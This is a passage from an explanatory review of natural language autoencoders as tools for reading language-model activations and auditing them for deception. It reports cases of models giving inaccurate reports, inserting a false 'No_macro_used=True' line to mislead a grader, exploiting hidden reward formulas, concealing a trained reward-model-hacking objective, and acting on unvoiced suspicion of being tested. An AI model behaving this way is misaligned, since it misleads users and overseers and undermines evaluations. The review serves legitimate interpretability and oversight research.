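Some evidence suggests that activations carry this sort of conclusion. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such transcripts, the decoded text mentioned that language well before the model wrote anything in it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. In one, "Russian" appeared even before the prompt's reference to vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated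 the prompts into English but not the responses.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B and asked Qwen to guess facts about a text's author, such as their native language. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better when given text decoded from a few of its own activations than when given the author's text. So the activations held information that Qwen used poorly, or not at all, when asked directly.

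An activation still contains only the information the model has brought to that token. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that a probe recovered specific facts from a Qwen model's activations about a third as accurately as it recovered the general subject. The activation at "good order" might therefore represent a reassuring answer about a used car but not the inspection result. The FVE wouldn't reveal this omission, because one missing fact may account for very little of the variance.

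Someone also has to choose which tokens to decode. An NLA generates about 500 tokens per activation, so decoding all of the dealer's 900-token conversation would produce about 450,000 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to decode every token in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Signs of deception in the decoded text

In one test of Claude Opus 4.6, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although its system prompt told it to report results accurately. (The prompt also said that the user couldn't see the tool's output.)

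The decoded text suggested that Claude had worked out 491 while reading the question and then relied on that answer. It also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Claude gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported the first part of this account, since a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active early on and outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. The graph provides no evidence about whether Claude meant to mislead anyone.

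If the references to deception had come only from the system prompt's mention of hidden outputs, they would probably have appeared at other tokens too. A useful control would be to run the same conversation with a tool that returned 491.

The explanation for the number could be guessed without an NLA. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, described the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for possible causes. Both put the precomputed answer first in all ten attempts. A guess still needs evidence, which the decoded text and the graph provided here.

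In a second case, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" in its script. The decoded text described the line as a way to mislead the grader. Anyone who read the script could see that the line was false. The NLA added a motive, which can't be confirmed from the script.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for firmer evidence in a simpler setting. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the decoded text $z$ from one token of the formula, changed "rewarded" to "penalised" to get $z'$, and calculated

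$$\Delta = R(z') - R(z).$$

Adding a multiple of $\Delta$ to the activation at that token made odd answers more common than adding a random direction did. The edited text did not mention odd answers as the goal, so the effect is better evidence than it would be if the edit had inserted the desired word.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept that the state affects the choice but question whether the state is a belief. The edit might work like an extra sentence in the prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The behaviour was also fragile, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't reproduce it on Anthropic's public service.

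Bazzani and Mossing ran a test closer to the false report about software tests. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it invented a result without admitting it. The decoded text sometimes contained phrases like "mock license records", which suggest that Qwen represented the result as invented. The judge wrongly flagged about 1% of the transcripts without an invention. These results are more encouraging than those from the Secret Agenda game, where most features labelled as related to deception stayed inactive during lies.

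These inventions also left traces on many tokens. Averaging the activations over more tokens made the NLA more likely to reveal the invention, until the average included tokens outside the invented text. For models with a secret word, averaging made the results worse, because the word showed up mainly at the start of the assistant's turn. Averaging might also hide a lie that affected only a few tokens. Results on the invention test varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use it to compare different kinds of NLA.

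### Suspecting a test without mentioning it

If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, the test may reveal little about how it would behave in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined whether NLAs can detect this suspicion when Opus 4.6 doesn't voice it. For each transcript, they decoded 50 random tokens from the model's responses. A grader model counted the transcript as aware if at least one of the 50 resulting texts referred to an evaluation, rather than just describing the task's format. Two of the researchers graded 186 texts by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

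The share of aware transcripts was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 Claude never voiced any suspicion. Anthropic gives some of the individual figures:

| Transcripts | Aware according to the decoded text |
|---|---|
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Real use of claude.ai | Under 1% |

In a further comparison, the method flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions inside Anthropic. Both were conversations about designing evaluations.

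Because one marked text in 50 is enough to flag a transcript, the results are sensitive to rare grading errors. If the grader wrongly marked one text in 1,000, it would flag about 5% of transcripts by mistake. The low rate in real use suggests that such errors are rarer than that, so they are unlikely to explain figures of 16% or 26%. Results just above 5% are less convincing, because the researchers based that threshold on only 50 coding sessions.

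The method can also miss awareness that the model states openly. On the blackmail test, Claude voiced suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. Voiced suspicion takes up only a small part of a response of several thousand tokens, and if it took up 1%, a sample of 50 tokens would miss it about 60% of the time. But sampling can't be the whole explanation, because even tokens right next to the voiced suspicion produced decoded text that didn't express it. Finding no deception in an NLA's output is therefore weak evidence that a model is honest.

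Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers tested the measure indirectly. They steered Claude towards or away from representing a test, and measured awareness moved in the expected direction on all six evaluations. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, measured awareness stayed the same or fell on every one, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

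Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing artificial-looking prompts, or the format of a benchmark, would respond to these changes in the same way. This objection seems strong for SWE-bench, where the decoded text sometimes named the benchmark. Recognising a familiar format is different from believing that one is being tested, or from behaving better because of that belief. The objection seems weaker for the blackmail test, where the decoded text described the scenario as a manipulation.

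### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

The most direct test of whether NLAs can uncover a hidden aim used a model organism from earlier research at Anthropic. It is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that tries to please reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training. The researchers first trained it on documents about an invented University of Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate and an aversion to recommending doctors. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases while concealing that it was doing so.

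An auditing agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the cause of the model's odd behaviour. It could talk to the model and, depending on the experimental condition, use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the model knew its habits matched documented flaws in reward models. Reporting a habit, such as the chocolate, wasn't enough.

Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, even those with other interpretability tools. NLAs also helped agents that could search all of the training data, while SAEs didn't reliably help in any condition. When agents could search only the text from the first stage, they often found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and an NLA gave no benefit. Agents that could search all the data did worse than this group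 because they assumed the cause was in the second stage and mostly searched there.

A success rate of 12% to 15% is low for a single audit. Ten independent audits, each with a 13% chance of success, would have about a 75% chance of at least one success, but someone would then have to recognise the correct report among the ten.

The SAE did find some of the individual quirks; for example, it had a feature for chocolate in recipes. The researchers had trained both tools on general text that excluded the Oxford documents. Recipes are common in that text, but reward-model biases are not. Earlier work had also found that SAEs trained without these documents lack a clear feature for reward-model bias. An NLA doesn't need one, because it can express the idea by combining words in a sentence. In successful audits, the agent typically got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found decoded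 text describing this as a known reward-model bias.

The NLA also had the advantage that its two parts started as copies of the model organism and so already contained its knowledge of the Oxford study. The verbaliser could have recognised chocolate in the activation and added the rest from memory. Some evidence against this comes from NLAs that the researchers trained on a later layer. Their decoded text mentioned specific biases but not reward models, although they presumably had the same knowledge.

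Tests with secret words provide further evidence. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalisers to fine-tuned models that the verbalisers had never been trained on, each of which concealed the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The decoded text contained the right word at 14% to 27% of positions. The prompts were identical for all three words, so the verbaliser can't have got the word from them. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) decoded the differences between the activations of such models and those of their originals, and recovered the word for most models.

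The result from the later layer also shows that choosing a layer is a practical problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a layer just before the middle of the model because earlier work had found a relevant feature there. An auditor with an unfamiliar model would have no such guide and could choose a layer that shows the quirks but not the reason for them. Bazzani and Mossing reduced this problem by giving the verbaliser activations from 28 layers at once. This helped it detect information from early layers, and its results on most other tests stayed about the same or improved.

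### How much of the text is true

NLAs often invent details. Given a text about Korean historical records, one named a particular source that the text didn't mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an independent study, reports that the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about a text were 64% accurate for themes, 28% for people and other named entities, and 24% for details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes, and give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, because such claims are more often true.

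The independent study also retrained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B to test how much the result depends on Claude's warm-up descriptions. In a mild version, Claude ended every description with a call to destroy Carthage. The main stage of training removed this sentence in fewer than 100 steps, presumably because it used up space without helping the reconstructor. In a harsher version, Claude had to make every statement false. The resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for a normal one, but 99.3% of its claims were implausible.

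So a description can be false and still produce a good reconstruction. This is likely because even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the reconstructor seems to rely most on that part. An NLA trained only on the last paragraph of each description still reached 0.67.

The normal NLA for Qwen wasn't very accurate either. Only 21% of its claims were plausible after the warm-up, and 7.6% at the end of training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training for the Claude models. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) agrees with the independent study that standard training adds unsupported details, but also finds that it makes the text more useful for predicting what the model does. Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards the verbaliser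 for describing the range of activations that fit its text. It kept the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in invented details.

Dingeto tested claims by replacing each with a false one and measuring whether the reconstruction got worse. For a released Qwen NLA, the reconstruction got worse for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. This is a lower bound, because the same kind of test often missed a topic that the activation was known to contain. Still, it shows that training barely penalizes errors in most details.

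Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones. When they applied it throughout training, the text became vaguer, which is an easy way to avoid errors. Applying it only in a short final phase worked better and made the claims considerably more accurate. But a judge can reward only what it can check against the text, so a claim that the model intends to mislead someone would be neither rewarded nor penalized.

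### Telling a true account from a close false one

Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score can show that a reader will understand the text correctly. If the verbaliser swapped the words "passed" and "failed" and the reconstructor swapped them back, every reconstruction would be as good as before, but a reader would be wrong about whether the brakes had passed.

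Denamganaï then measured how much readers learn in practice, using released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B. For each of about 95 conversations, a model wrote one true account and eight false ones that changed one or two claims. Another model read the decoded text and tried to pick out the true account. If $A$ is its score and $A_0$ is its score with decoded text from an unrelated conversation, the gain is

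$$\frac{A - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

The gain from the decoded text was 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, compared with 92% to 100% from the transcript. The decoded text was much more useful for identifying which conversation an account came from, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen depending on the method.

The test used one activation near the end of each conversation and two fairly small models, so an auditor may be able to learn more from many tokens of a stronger model. Its questions were also about facts that anyone could find in the transcript. But the pattern is a bad sign for detecting deception, because "the brakes passed inspection" and "the brakes failed inspection" are the kind of close alternatives that readers struggled to tell apart.

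### Finding the cause of a behaviour

An explanation of deception should also identify what caused the false statement. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues tested whether interpretability tools help identify causes. They collected odd behaviour from ordinary conversations and edited the prompts. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a function with parameters named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

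A predictor model, Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted whether each edit would change the behaviour. It always had the transcript, and in some conditions it could also use an NLA, an activation oracle or an SAE with labels. None of these tools improved its predictions. The NLA's decoded text usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but it stated that the cause led to the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

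Two other studies found a similar gap when they tested hints that point to a wrong answer. Denamganaï trained a probe that could detect from the activation whether a hint had caused the model's answer, but the decoded text never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing found that neither their improved NLA nor training beyond the first 100 steps made it easier to tell whether a hint had misled Qwen. The probe result suggests that the verbaliser leaves out at least some relevant information that is in the activation.

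Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the same tools do well on model organisms because narrow training can leave a concept active that appears nowhere in the prompt, such as a secret word or the biases of reward models. An auditor can then look for whatever seems out of place. In the dealer's conversation, the brakes, the inspection and the sale are all in the prompt, so decoded text that mentioned all three would not show whether the assistant hid the failed inspection in order to sell the car.
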